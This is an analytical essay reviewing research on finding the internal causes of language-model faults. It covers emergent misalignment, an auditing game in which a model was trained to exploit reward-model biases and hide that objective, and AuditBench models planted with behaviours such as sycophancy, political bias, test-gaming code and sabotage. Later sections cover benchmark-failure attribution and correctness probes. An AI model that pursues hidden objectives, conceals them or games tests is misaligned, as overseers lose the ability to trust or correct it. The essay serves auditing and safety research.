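Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that the effect is ordinary generalization from the training data, strongest on questions that the original model represents similarly to the training questions. To test this, they averaged the original model's activations on the training questions and measured how far the activations for each of 822 test questions were from that average.

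After fine-tuning, the closer questions drew more harmful answers. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Distance predicts the harm of a single answer less well than −0.73 suggests, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and used the best layer for each model. But the pattern appeared across many layers, and it resembles the coupling between the pictures of vine snakes and clocks.

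Li and colleagues also tested whether the misalignment direction is the same for different kinds of data. The table gives average cosines between directions from versions of the same model:

| Model | Training sets | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and unusual tastes | 0.80 |
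| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and unusual tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

Training on bad medical advice produced a direction more similar to the one from training on harmless musical tastes than to the one from training on the same medical advice written as code. The direction therefore depends on the format of the training data as well as its content. Misalignment was also 52.5% lower on average when the training data was in code format.

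The cosines indicate when ablation should transfer. If two directions have cosine c, removing the first reduces the readout of the second by a fraction c². A cosine of 0.8 gives a 64% reduction, which could suppress much of the behaviour. A cosine of −0.04 gives a reduction of less than 0.2%, so ablating the insecure-code direction should do almost nothing to a model trained on medical advice.

After medical training, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating the model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code version raised it to 15.28%. The small overlap between the two directions can't explain the increase. The insecure-code direction may carry something that normally restrains bad answers, or this model may be sensitive to ablation in general. Ablating random directions would help distinguish these possibilities.

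Evidence from directions, attention heads and transfer between versions is consistent with a single cause of misalignment when the same model is trained on different kinds of bad advice. A single cause does not explain all the training sets that produce misalignment, since insecure code and bad advice can work through nearly unrelated directions. Similar faults in two models may therefore have different internal causes, even if the models started with the same weights.

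### A cause installed by fine-tuning

A cause that experimenters install is probably easier to find than one that forms in ordinary training. Experimenters train the model on thousands of examples in a row that teach the same fault, and they can compare the model just before this training with the model just after. OpenAI's Wang and colleagues note that the fault should then be among the most noticeable internal changes. They also knew which behaviour they were trying to explain. By contrast, a shortcut that a network learns in pre-training develops alongside everything else it learns, so researchers have no earlier version that lacks only that shortcut.

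Diluting the bad training data can weaken the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on half bad advice and half ordinary chat, and only one became noticeably misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%, give or take 8 points. Errors usually make up a much smaller share of ordinary training data and are less uniform. When OpenAI's researchers used data written by people instead of by a model, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

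Even an installed cause that is compact in the activations may be hard to locate in the weights. Nadaf tried three weight edits to remove the persona directions from fine-tuned models, and none removed the misalignment. In one attempt, the part of the weight change that matched these directions was only 0.3% of the total, and subtracting it made no useful difference. After another edit, adding the directions to the activations brought the misaligned preferences back at the same dose as in an unedited model. All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weight changes. The resulting changes overlapped little with those made by fine-tuning, so a more accurate method might still succeed.

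## Finding a planted common cause without being told what it is

The researchers who studied emergent misalignment knew what was wrong with the fine-tuning data before they looked inside the models, but someone diagnosing a real fault usually has only the symptoms. To imitate that situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have dozens of odd habits with a single cause, then asked four teams to find it. The habits included adding chocolate to unsuitable recipes, writing Python variable names in a style that Python programmers avoid, and asking people about their favourite sports teams. Others applied only to poems or to text in a particular language.

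### One objective, dozens of habits

Developers often train a chat model using a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. The chat model learns to write replies that score well. If the reward model overrates some kind of reply, the chat model can learn to produce it even though people don't like it.

Marks and colleagues invented 52 such biases. They first trained a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, on fictional documents about the discovery of these biases, such as reward models favouring chocolate in recipes. This taught the model only what reward models supposedly prefer. The researchers then trained it to act on most of these preferences and not to mention them when asked.

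A model could get through the second stage by learning a separate habit for each bias, or by learning the single rule of doing whatever reward models prefer. The single rule would also apply to biases the model had read about but never practised, so the researchers left five biases out of the second stage to see whether the model would exploit them anyway.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They generated six replies to each prompt and counted how many biases each reply exploited. They filtered out examples that involved the five held-out biases, then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring replies to the two lowest-scoring ones. The model went on to exploit the held-out biases substantially more often than it had after training on the documents alone.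 If the model had learned a single rule, we would expect training on some biases to increase its use of others in this way.

A simpler method, training the model only to imitate the high-scoring replies, did not have this effect. The model exploited the practised biases more often than before, but the held-out ones less often. The same documents and similar examples can therefore produce either a general objective or a collection of habits. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some replies in which a held-out bias could have appeared but didn't, and that imitating these replies taught the model to avoid that bias.

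Another test used preferences that were not in the documents. The model read several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then answered a question about a different article. A model that aims to please reward models should adopt the preference more readily if the article attributes it to a reward model than if it attributes it to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. During training, this difference grew by 11 percentage points in the Claude model. In Llama it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped, so the evidence for a single objective is weaker for Llama.

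### Four teams and what they could see

None of the four teams knew the objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, which draws on interviews with two of the researchers, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The first three found the objective, and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. Marks said such audits took teams "a few days".

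This is weak evidence about which tools matter. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the fourth team would have been the one to fail a quarter of the time. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two they needed. Other results from the same model and its Llama copy help separate the contributions of questioning, searching the data and inspecting features.

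Questioning can work if the investigator avoids addressing the model as an assistant. One method has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the original study, 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the reward-model biases. At that rate, 100 independent samples would include at least one such message about 70% of the time. Another method has the model complete an unfinished passage about "the assistant". Of these completions, 11.4% revealed something about the biases, so 20 independent samples would include at least one that did about 91% of the time.

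The second method requires a clue, however. In the example from Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, the passage mentions the chocolate in recipes and breaks off just before naming the root cause, so only an investigator who had already noticed the chocolate could have written it. Neither method worked on the finished Llama copy, where the rate of revealing answers fell to nearly zero.

Searching the training data is more direct, because the documents state the cause explicitly. An investigator who notices the chocolate could search for it and find a document that attributes it to reward models, without any understanding of the network.

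Inspecting features can reveal a connection between habits that have no words in common. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to the Llama copy and examined the 20 features most active where the model was about to reply. One was active when the model quoted a country's population in parentheses, wrote unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the fictional documents. The autoencoder was available before the experiment, so nobody had adapted it to this model.

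The feature looks like a trace of the common cause, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical subjects as well as machine learning, so its usual meaning would have been a confusing clue. The researchers also did not test whether switching the feature off stops the habits.

### Replacing the teams with an automated investigator

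Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure its success rate. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a language-model investigator that could question the Claude model, search its training data and inspect its features. The investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts. Its developers concluded that feature inspection and a search tool that matches passages by meaning were both key to success.

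The investigator often became fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. If runs were independent, at least one in a group of four would succeed 43% of the time, so pooling many runs should have done better than 42%. Perhaps the runs tended to fail together, or the correct answer was overlooked among the wrong ones. The 42% may also somewhat overstate how well the investigator works, since Anthropic used this game both to develop it and to test it.

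Checking for a suspected behaviour was much easier. A second automated system, which received a description of the behaviour in advance, built tests that distinguished models that had it from models that didn't in 88% of runs. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison with 13% is rough, but it suggests that the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis.

### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

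*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or becoming peppier as a conversation continued. For each behaviour, some models learned from 40,000 documents describing it, and others from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Each model also had one of two kinds of extra training that made it less likely to admit the behaviour.

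The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the model under study, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Every combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
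| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied replies whose opening words are fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful conditions, a second language model wrote the varied inputs. When the investigator had to write them itself, the same techniques succeeded only 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator could use text continuation but had no second model to write inputs, it never used text continuation. Much of the advantage therefore came from trying many different inputs.

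Tools that work on the model's activations did worse than the best forms of questioning. They helped most with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and gone through the milder extra training. On these models, the five tools succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations and gone through the same extra training, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger extra training. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall on any type of model.

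Access to a model's internals did help in particular cases. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. After seeing features related to AI governance, the investigator asked about regulation and found the bias in eight runs. But the investigator found it in 15 runs by having the model continue varied texts, and in 15 by fixing the opening words of its replies, so access to the internals was not essential.

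The investigator often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Summaries of other conversations explicitly described the peppy model's growing enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for excessive agreement with the user. A stronger investigator might draw better conclusions from the same evidence.

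An additional tool can also distract the investigator. When it had the conversation summaries, it put questions to the model only about a third as often as without them. It found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a bias about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads.

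The scoring doesn't penalize such false leads, because one correct guess in ten is enough. A developer who wanted to repair the model would still have to work out which guess to act on. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in a small test. A person working with an automated investigator identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. But the sabotage was overt, so it was comparatively easy to detect.

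### When questioning already gives the answer

A tool that examines a model's internals can look useful only because the investigator did not question the model well enough. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark that separates the tool's benefit from the effect of poor questioning. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy's hidden rule used one to four of them. Some copies learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a confident but false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

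An automated investigator saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of a tool, and had to predict the other 90. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can improve the accuracy of the best possible predictor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's decision on a new input X, D is the set of decisions already seen, V is the model's explanation, and W is the tool's output. I measures how much W adds to what D, V and X already reveal about Y. If V reveals the rule, W adds nothing, so the gain must be zero.

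When the model's explanations were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that examines the model's internals. When they were false or missing, gradient methods, which estimate how strongly the decision responds to each piece of information, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how internal features influence the output, gave no reliable benefit. Their results mostly reflected which pieces of information were present and what values they had, whether or not the rule used them. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest improvements over the gradient methods.

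Zhong and colleagues regard a planted rule as an easy case, so they think tools that fail on it are unlikely to solve harder ones. That is reasonable for rules of this kind, though a two-billion-parameter model deciding about cars is very different from a chat model with an objective. Neither *Pando* nor *AuditBench* gave the investigator access to the training data, so neither tested the search tool that helped to solve the original game.

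### Are planted causes too easy to find?

The training documents described the original objective, and the teams that found it could search a sample of that data. Nobody writes a description of a shortcut that a network learns by accident, so success in the blind exercise may be weak evidence that teams could find such a shortcut.

*AuditBench* supports this objection by comparing the same behaviours planted through documents that describe them and through demonstrations that don't. The best tool, which has the model continue varied texts, succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Given its overall average of 58.0%, its success rate on models trained on demonstrations must have been about 31%. Text continuation resembles the format of the documents, so the tool may often have recovered the description itself.

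Demonstrations are not a natural cause either, and fine-tuning on them seems to leave a concentrated trace in the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that compares each table of weights before and after fine-tuning and keeps only the strongest direction of change:

W_after − W_before ≈ σuvᵀ

where u and v are lists of numbers, each scaled to length 1, and σ is the size of the change. This was enough to isolate planted behaviours in the AuditBench models. But a shortcut learned in pre-training leaves no earlier version to compare.

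*Would this change your answer?* (2026), another study of interpretability tools, says it is unclear whether an advantage measured on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Planted causes may not always be easier to find, because a weakly planted one gives investigators few symptoms to work with. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven displayed their planted behaviour in more than half of their replies to suitable prompts and at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above the ordinary model's. The 13 were probably the smaller versions of the AuditBench models, not the Llama versions behind the success rates above, but some failures to find a behaviour could still reflect how rarely the model displayed it.

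In AuditBench, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also found a common cause that nobody had planted. Some models continued past the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. An automated check for unintended behaviour found this in 2,240 of 11,060 transcripts, all but five of them from models that had received the stronger extra training. On average, 11.2% of the examples in that training data mistakenly presented a user's message as the reply to imitate. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of invented messages on a set of test prompts fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

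This diagnosis didn't depend on a written description of the fault or on inspecting features. But the symptom was easy to notice, and the researchers had similar models without it for comparison. They would have neither advantage if the fault were subtle and every model had it.

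## Benchmark failures examined through the model's internals

Ordinary benchmark failures, like the invented user messages in AuditBench, are faults that nobody planted. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 such failures from small Qwen3 models and looked for their causes inside the models.

### One wrong token and its replacement

Tan and colleagues reduced each failure to a choice between two tokens. Four language models read the failed answer and proposed the first token at which it went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two proposals agreed. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would have put the answer back on course. They also required the model to have preferred the wrong token by more than 1 point in raw score, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. About 196 failures, roughly a fifth, met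 these conditions:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Clean pairs of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 265 | 55 (20.8%) |
| GAIA2 | long tasks with simulated apps | 300 | 51 (17.0%) |
| MATH | mathematics problems | 91 | 37 (40.7%) |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 53 (19.6%) |

The researchers excluded about two thirds of failures on IFEval and GAIA2 because they found no suitable replacement. The results therefore apply to mistakes that depend on a single token, and may not hold for those that build up over several steps.

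The quantity to explain is the difference in raw score between the two tokens:

Δ = ℓ(wrong) − ℓ(right)

Taking the difference leaves out anything that raises both scores equally. Tan and colleagues divided Δ among the input tokens with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output. If a token has activations h₁, h₂ and so on at some layer, its contribution is approximately

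R = Σ hₖ × (∂Δ/∂hₖ)

which multiplies each activation by the rate at which Δ changes with it. Suppose Δ = 3a − 2b, with a = 2 and b = 1. Then Δ is 4, of which a contributes +6 and b contributes −2. In this simple case, the contributions add up to Δ, and each equals the change from setting that activation to zero. A real network is not linear, so the method adjusts the rates of change and gives only estimates. Positive contributions support the wrong token, and negative ones support the right token.

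An attribution graph applies the same calculation between layers. Each node is the network's internal state at one token and one layer, and each edge shows how much an earlier state contributed to a later one. The researchers removed weak nodes and edges, leaving the main routes from the input to the wrong token.

### Neglected instructions and wrong digits

In one IFEval case, the user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. Attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in this model, but clearly did in a model with 4 billion parameters.

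On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the input tokens' contributions alone revealed a pattern in most of the clean cases. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little weight on relevant tokens. Too much weight on irrelevant tokens was also common, especially on GAIA2 and EvalPlus.

Many of the MATH failures remained unexplained even with an attribution graph. In one, the model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. It had made a mistake in the calculation rather than overlooked a word in the question. The graph could not show the error because it adds up the contributions of all the neurons at each token and layer.

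The most common pattern partly redescribes the failures. A model that writes a comma after being asked not to use any has given the request too little weight, whatever the reason. But a model can also fail when it takes the relevant tokens into account. In another IFEval case, the model had to repeat a request and then answer it, starting with a pair of angle brackets. Instead it wrote "First", the next word of the prompt. The earlier mentions of brackets counted heavily against "First", and at layer 16 they briefly outweighed the support for it. Later layers then added more support for "First", which finished 5.25 points ahead.

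The labels also depend on judgement. When two people classified the patterns independently, they agreed on only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed the definitions, they agreed on 83% of coding failures.

A test on 60 failures supports the attributions. The researchers masked the tokens with the largest contributions until the model no longer favoured the wrong token. This took 1.7 tokens on average, compared with 3.7 when they ranked tokens by ordinary gradients. However, the model may then have favoured a different wrong token, so the test does not show that masking corrected the answers.

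Tan and colleagues also gave the smallest model's IFEval failures to larger Qwen3 models. The larger models got most of them right, and the instructions now counted in favour of the right token. The researchers conclude that the larger models are better for the right reasons. However, the comparison favours the larger models because the researchers chose cases that the smallest model got wrong. In Jordan's experiment, retraining with a new seed corrected about 38% of a network's errors without improving it on average. A second 0.6-billion-parameter model with a different seed would therefore be a useful baseline. The shift in attribution also partly follows from the corrections, because the contributions add up to roughly Δ, which is negative when a model prefers the right token.

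### Two groupings that disagree

If a few internal causes produced most of these failures, the attribution graphs might fall into a few groups. Tan and colleagues looked for such groups among 23 failures that the input tokens alone had not explained.

The first description of each failure was based on how the preference for the wrong token built up from layer to layer. K-means sorted these profiles into three groups: 13 failures with steady growth, 7 with rapid early growth, and 3 with a late surge. The second description was based on where the preference came from, which could be other words in the text, a marker at the start that attracts attention regardless of content, or the last position itself.

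The researchers grouped the failures again by this second description and compared the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index. The index counts how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of failures belongs together, then corrects for chance. It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Here it was −0.004, so knowing how the preference for a wrong token had built up gave no information about where it came from.

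This is evidence against a small number of mechanisms that each affect both descriptions in a distinctive way, but it does not rule out shared causes. With only 23 failures, a weak relationship would be hard to detect, and a real cause might affect only one of the descriptions. Both descriptions reduce the graph to a few totals at the final token, so two failures that involve quite different neurons could look the same.

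The failures did resemble each other in where the largest changes in the contributions occurred, usually between layers 20 and 26 of the model's 28. Tan and colleagues therefore suggest that repairs should target the last six to eight layers, but they did not analyse correct answers in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues found that the same late layers produced both correct and incorrect signs, so these may be the layers where any output token is determined, whether it is right or wrong.

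### Seventeen kinds of error

Classifications based on the answers alone look much tidier. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. A language model compared each wrong answer with a reference answer or other models' correct answers, where available, and gave the first major error a short label. It then merged the labels into categories over several rounds. The most common categories were logical reasoning errors, missing required elements and computation errors.

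The number of categories depends partly on how finely the language model divides the errors. Errors in unit conversion have their own category, though they could count as errors in computation. The category for misunderstood specifications includes wrongly formatted parameters, which are similar to the errors in the separate formatting category.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that a small catalogue of errors makes reliability manageable. They accept that no finite set of repairs can cover every use of a language model. But they expect the same kinds of failure to recur within one fixed application, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction.

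They assume that the number of known categories grows at most logarithmically with the number of failures examined, and estimate that finding five more would take about 15 times as many failures. This estimate rests on the final counts from three classifications, and they acknowledge that nobody has published a curve showing how categories accumulate as failures are added. A language model condensing thousands of labels into a short list might also return a similar number of categories for almost any collection.

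Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that each category has its own repair, and they cite results from many earlier studies:

| Repair | Reported result | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Running calculations in Python | accuracy on hard arithmetic problems rose from 20.1% to 61.5% | misunderstood problems |
| Running code and returning the errors to the model | accuracy on a coding test rose from 80% to 96.3% | misunderstood specifications |
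| Blocking tokens that break a required format | invalid formats became impossible | errors of content |

Feedback from running code also helped with syntax errors but not with errors of logic. These repairs are therefore specific, which is one of the requirements for a shared cause in the sense used here. But they bypass the network's faults. Python replaces the network's arithmetic, so it corrects a wrong sum whether the network confused two digits, failed to carry or was biased toward the wrong sign. That the repair works shows that the errors all occurred in arithmetic, but the network may have made them for different reasons.

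One tool can also repair failures in several categories. Python, for example, helps with arithmetic, unit conversion, counting, lists and dates. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore treat the categories researchers name, the underlying kinds of failure, and the repairs as three separate things. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how closely the named categories match the underlying kinds.

### When the description and the mechanism differ

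Two errors can have the same description but different mechanisms. The comma in the itinerary and the missing angle brackets would both count as formatting errors. The word "commas" had no influence against the first error, whereas the tokens relevant to the second had a strong influence that was outweighed by a competing one. Strengthening the influence of "commas" might correct the first error, while correcting the second might require weakening the tendency to continue copying.

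Errors that look unrelated can also share a cause. Llama-3.2-1B's preference for the letter A caused wrong answers in every subject on Ali's exam. A reader would probably have labelled some of them chemistry errors and others law errors. Qwen2.5-72B's tendency to write minus signs could likewise cause errors in both a determinant and an integral.

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) goes beyond describing failures and tries to identify their causes by experiment. A language model first compares wrong solutions with correct ones and proposes conditions that make failure more likely, such as an area calculation or an easily overlooked constraint. The method then adds these conditions to questions the model answered correctly and removes them from questions it got wrong.

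Yang uses Shapley values to divide the effect among conditions that occur together. A condition's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, over every order in which the conditions could be added. In an invented example, a model fails on 10% of questions with neither condition, 40% with only condition A, 20% with only condition B and 70% with both. Adding A raises the failure rate by 30 points if B is absent and by 50 if B is present, so A's Shapley value is 40 points. B's is 20 points, and the two add up to the total increase of 60.

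Area calculation had the largest value, 0.37, in a group of elementary mathematics problems. This is stronger evidence than a label chosen after reading the answers, because the method changes the questions. But adding an area calculation may simply make a question harder and not show which part of the model fails. The ranking of the conditions was also unstable. When Yang repeated the analysis on different samples of 40 questions, the average rank correlation was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

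### The word "keys"

If a model's activations contain early signs of failure, those signs can be useful even when nobody knows the cause. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for such signs in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model. They gave it 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model got 239 right and 61 wrong.

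They measured how good a predictor was by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of failures it detects against the share of successes it wrongly flags as the alarm threshold changes. The AUC is also the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. A perfect predictor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUC near 0 means the predictor ranks nearly every such pair the wrong way round, so reversing its scores would make it very good.

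A simple classifier had an AUC of 0.929 using the 768 activations at layer 8, and 0.927 using the 100 sparse-autoencoder features that differed most between failures and successes. The autoencoder made the signal easier to name but did not improve the prediction.

The feature most strongly associated with failure was, on average, about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. Its label was about cryptographic keys, but in this test it was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with keys and on 19 of the other 255.

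These counts also show that the feature predicts failure only slightly better than the word "keys" alone. A rule that predicts failure whenever the sentence contains "keys" ranks 9,912 of the 14,579 possible pairs correctly and ties on another 4,610, which gives an AUC of 0.838, compared with 0.839 for the feature.

To find out whether the feature caused the failures, Moghadasi and Ghaderi switched it off at every token. The number of correct answers on the 45 sentences fell from three to two. They suggest that the feature may merely detect the word, that several features may share the effect, or that the damage may occur in an earlier layer. The second explanation deserves a further test, because the next nine features were almost as strongly associated with failure. Switching off all ten together would show whether some compensate for the loss of others. When they repeated the study with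 four other random samples of sentences, different features ranked first each time, but at least 75% of the sentences with keys still failed.

The word "keys" is a much better candidate for a shared cause than the feature. The sentences were random combinations of names, places and objects, so changing the object should correct most of the 42 failures. The reason for the word's effect is less clear. The model may have predicted "the", because "gave the keys to" often continues with "the car" or "the house" in ordinary English. The scoring would count that as a failure even though the model had not confused the two people. The researchers' released predictions would show whether this happened.

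The other 19 failures had no comparably strong sign. Without the sentences about keys, only five features differed significantly between failures and successes, down from 146. The high AUC on the full set therefore came largely from one group of errors.

### Correctness probes on new datasets

A classifier that reads some property from a network's activations is called a probe. If h is the list of activations, a linear probe for correctness estimates the probability that an answer is right as

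1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + b)))

where training on right and wrong answers sets the direction θ and the constant b.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained such probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found that the signal was strongest at the tokens that state the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUC values for one of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct:

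| Predictor | General knowledge | Pronouns and gender bias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest raw score among the answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A probe at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, must rely on signs that the model will find the question hard. For general knowledge, this probe achieves about three quarters of the best probe's improvement over chance. A probe can therefore predict many errors from the difficulty of the question, without detecting what goes wrong in the answer.

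Orgad and colleagues then tested probes on datasets they had not been trained on. The probes worked only when the training and test datasets required similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, they did no better than predictions from the model's output scores. The researchers conclude that the models have several separate signals of correctness instead of a universal one.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found the same pattern with three other small models and seven datasets. Probes trained on one set of factual questions worked on the other factual sets, but probes for biology and mathematics did not transfer well. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh.

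The title overstates how different the directions were. Two directions are orthogonal if their cosine is 0, but Azizian and colleagues describe cosines below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. In the 3,584 dimensions of the model used for their main results, two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.3 or 0.4 would be a substantial similarity. They also trained probes that use only a few dimensions, and found that probes trained on different datasets used mostly different dimensions. This is hard to interpret without a baseline, because several dimensions may contain the same information and a probe needs only one of them. Comparing probes trained on two halves of the same dataset would show how much overlap to expect.

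*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that poor transfer does not rule out a general direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between five types of true and false statements, but a probe trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those statements. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

But a direction that works on every dataset can still combine separate signals. Suppose right answers in one dataset have activations (1, 0) and wrong ones have (−1, 0), while in another dataset they have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on the first dataset has the direction (1, 0), which gives every answer in the second the same score, so its AUC there is 0.5. The direction (1, 1) separates right from wrong perfectly in both datasets, although the two signals are unrelated. Similarly, Azizian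 and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the specialized probes, and so did the simple sum of the separate directions.

A probe can also transfer poorly because researchers chose the wrong layer or training data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on simple statements, but their AUC was close to 0 on statements with "not". They had probably learned whether the words in a statement belong together, which "not" does not change. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on the MMLU exam than probes trained on MMLU questions. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations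 represent.

If one internal fault caused most errors and always left the same clear trace, a probe trained on one dataset should detect it in others. The poor transfer makes such a fault unlikely in the models tested, but errors within a dataset or a group of similar ones could still share causes. Even if a probe transferred well, the errors it predicted might not have a single cause. A model might be uncertain because it lacks a fact, misreads a question or loses track of a calculation, and a probe that detects uncertainty would predict all three kinds of error.

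The relationship between these signals can also change during training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes transferred much better between factual statements and sycophancy in base models than in the chat models made from them, and that the two directions were more similar in the base models. The additional training that produced the chat models therefore seems to have separated signals that previously overlapped, so a probe that detects both kinds of falsehood in a base model may miss one of them in the chat model.
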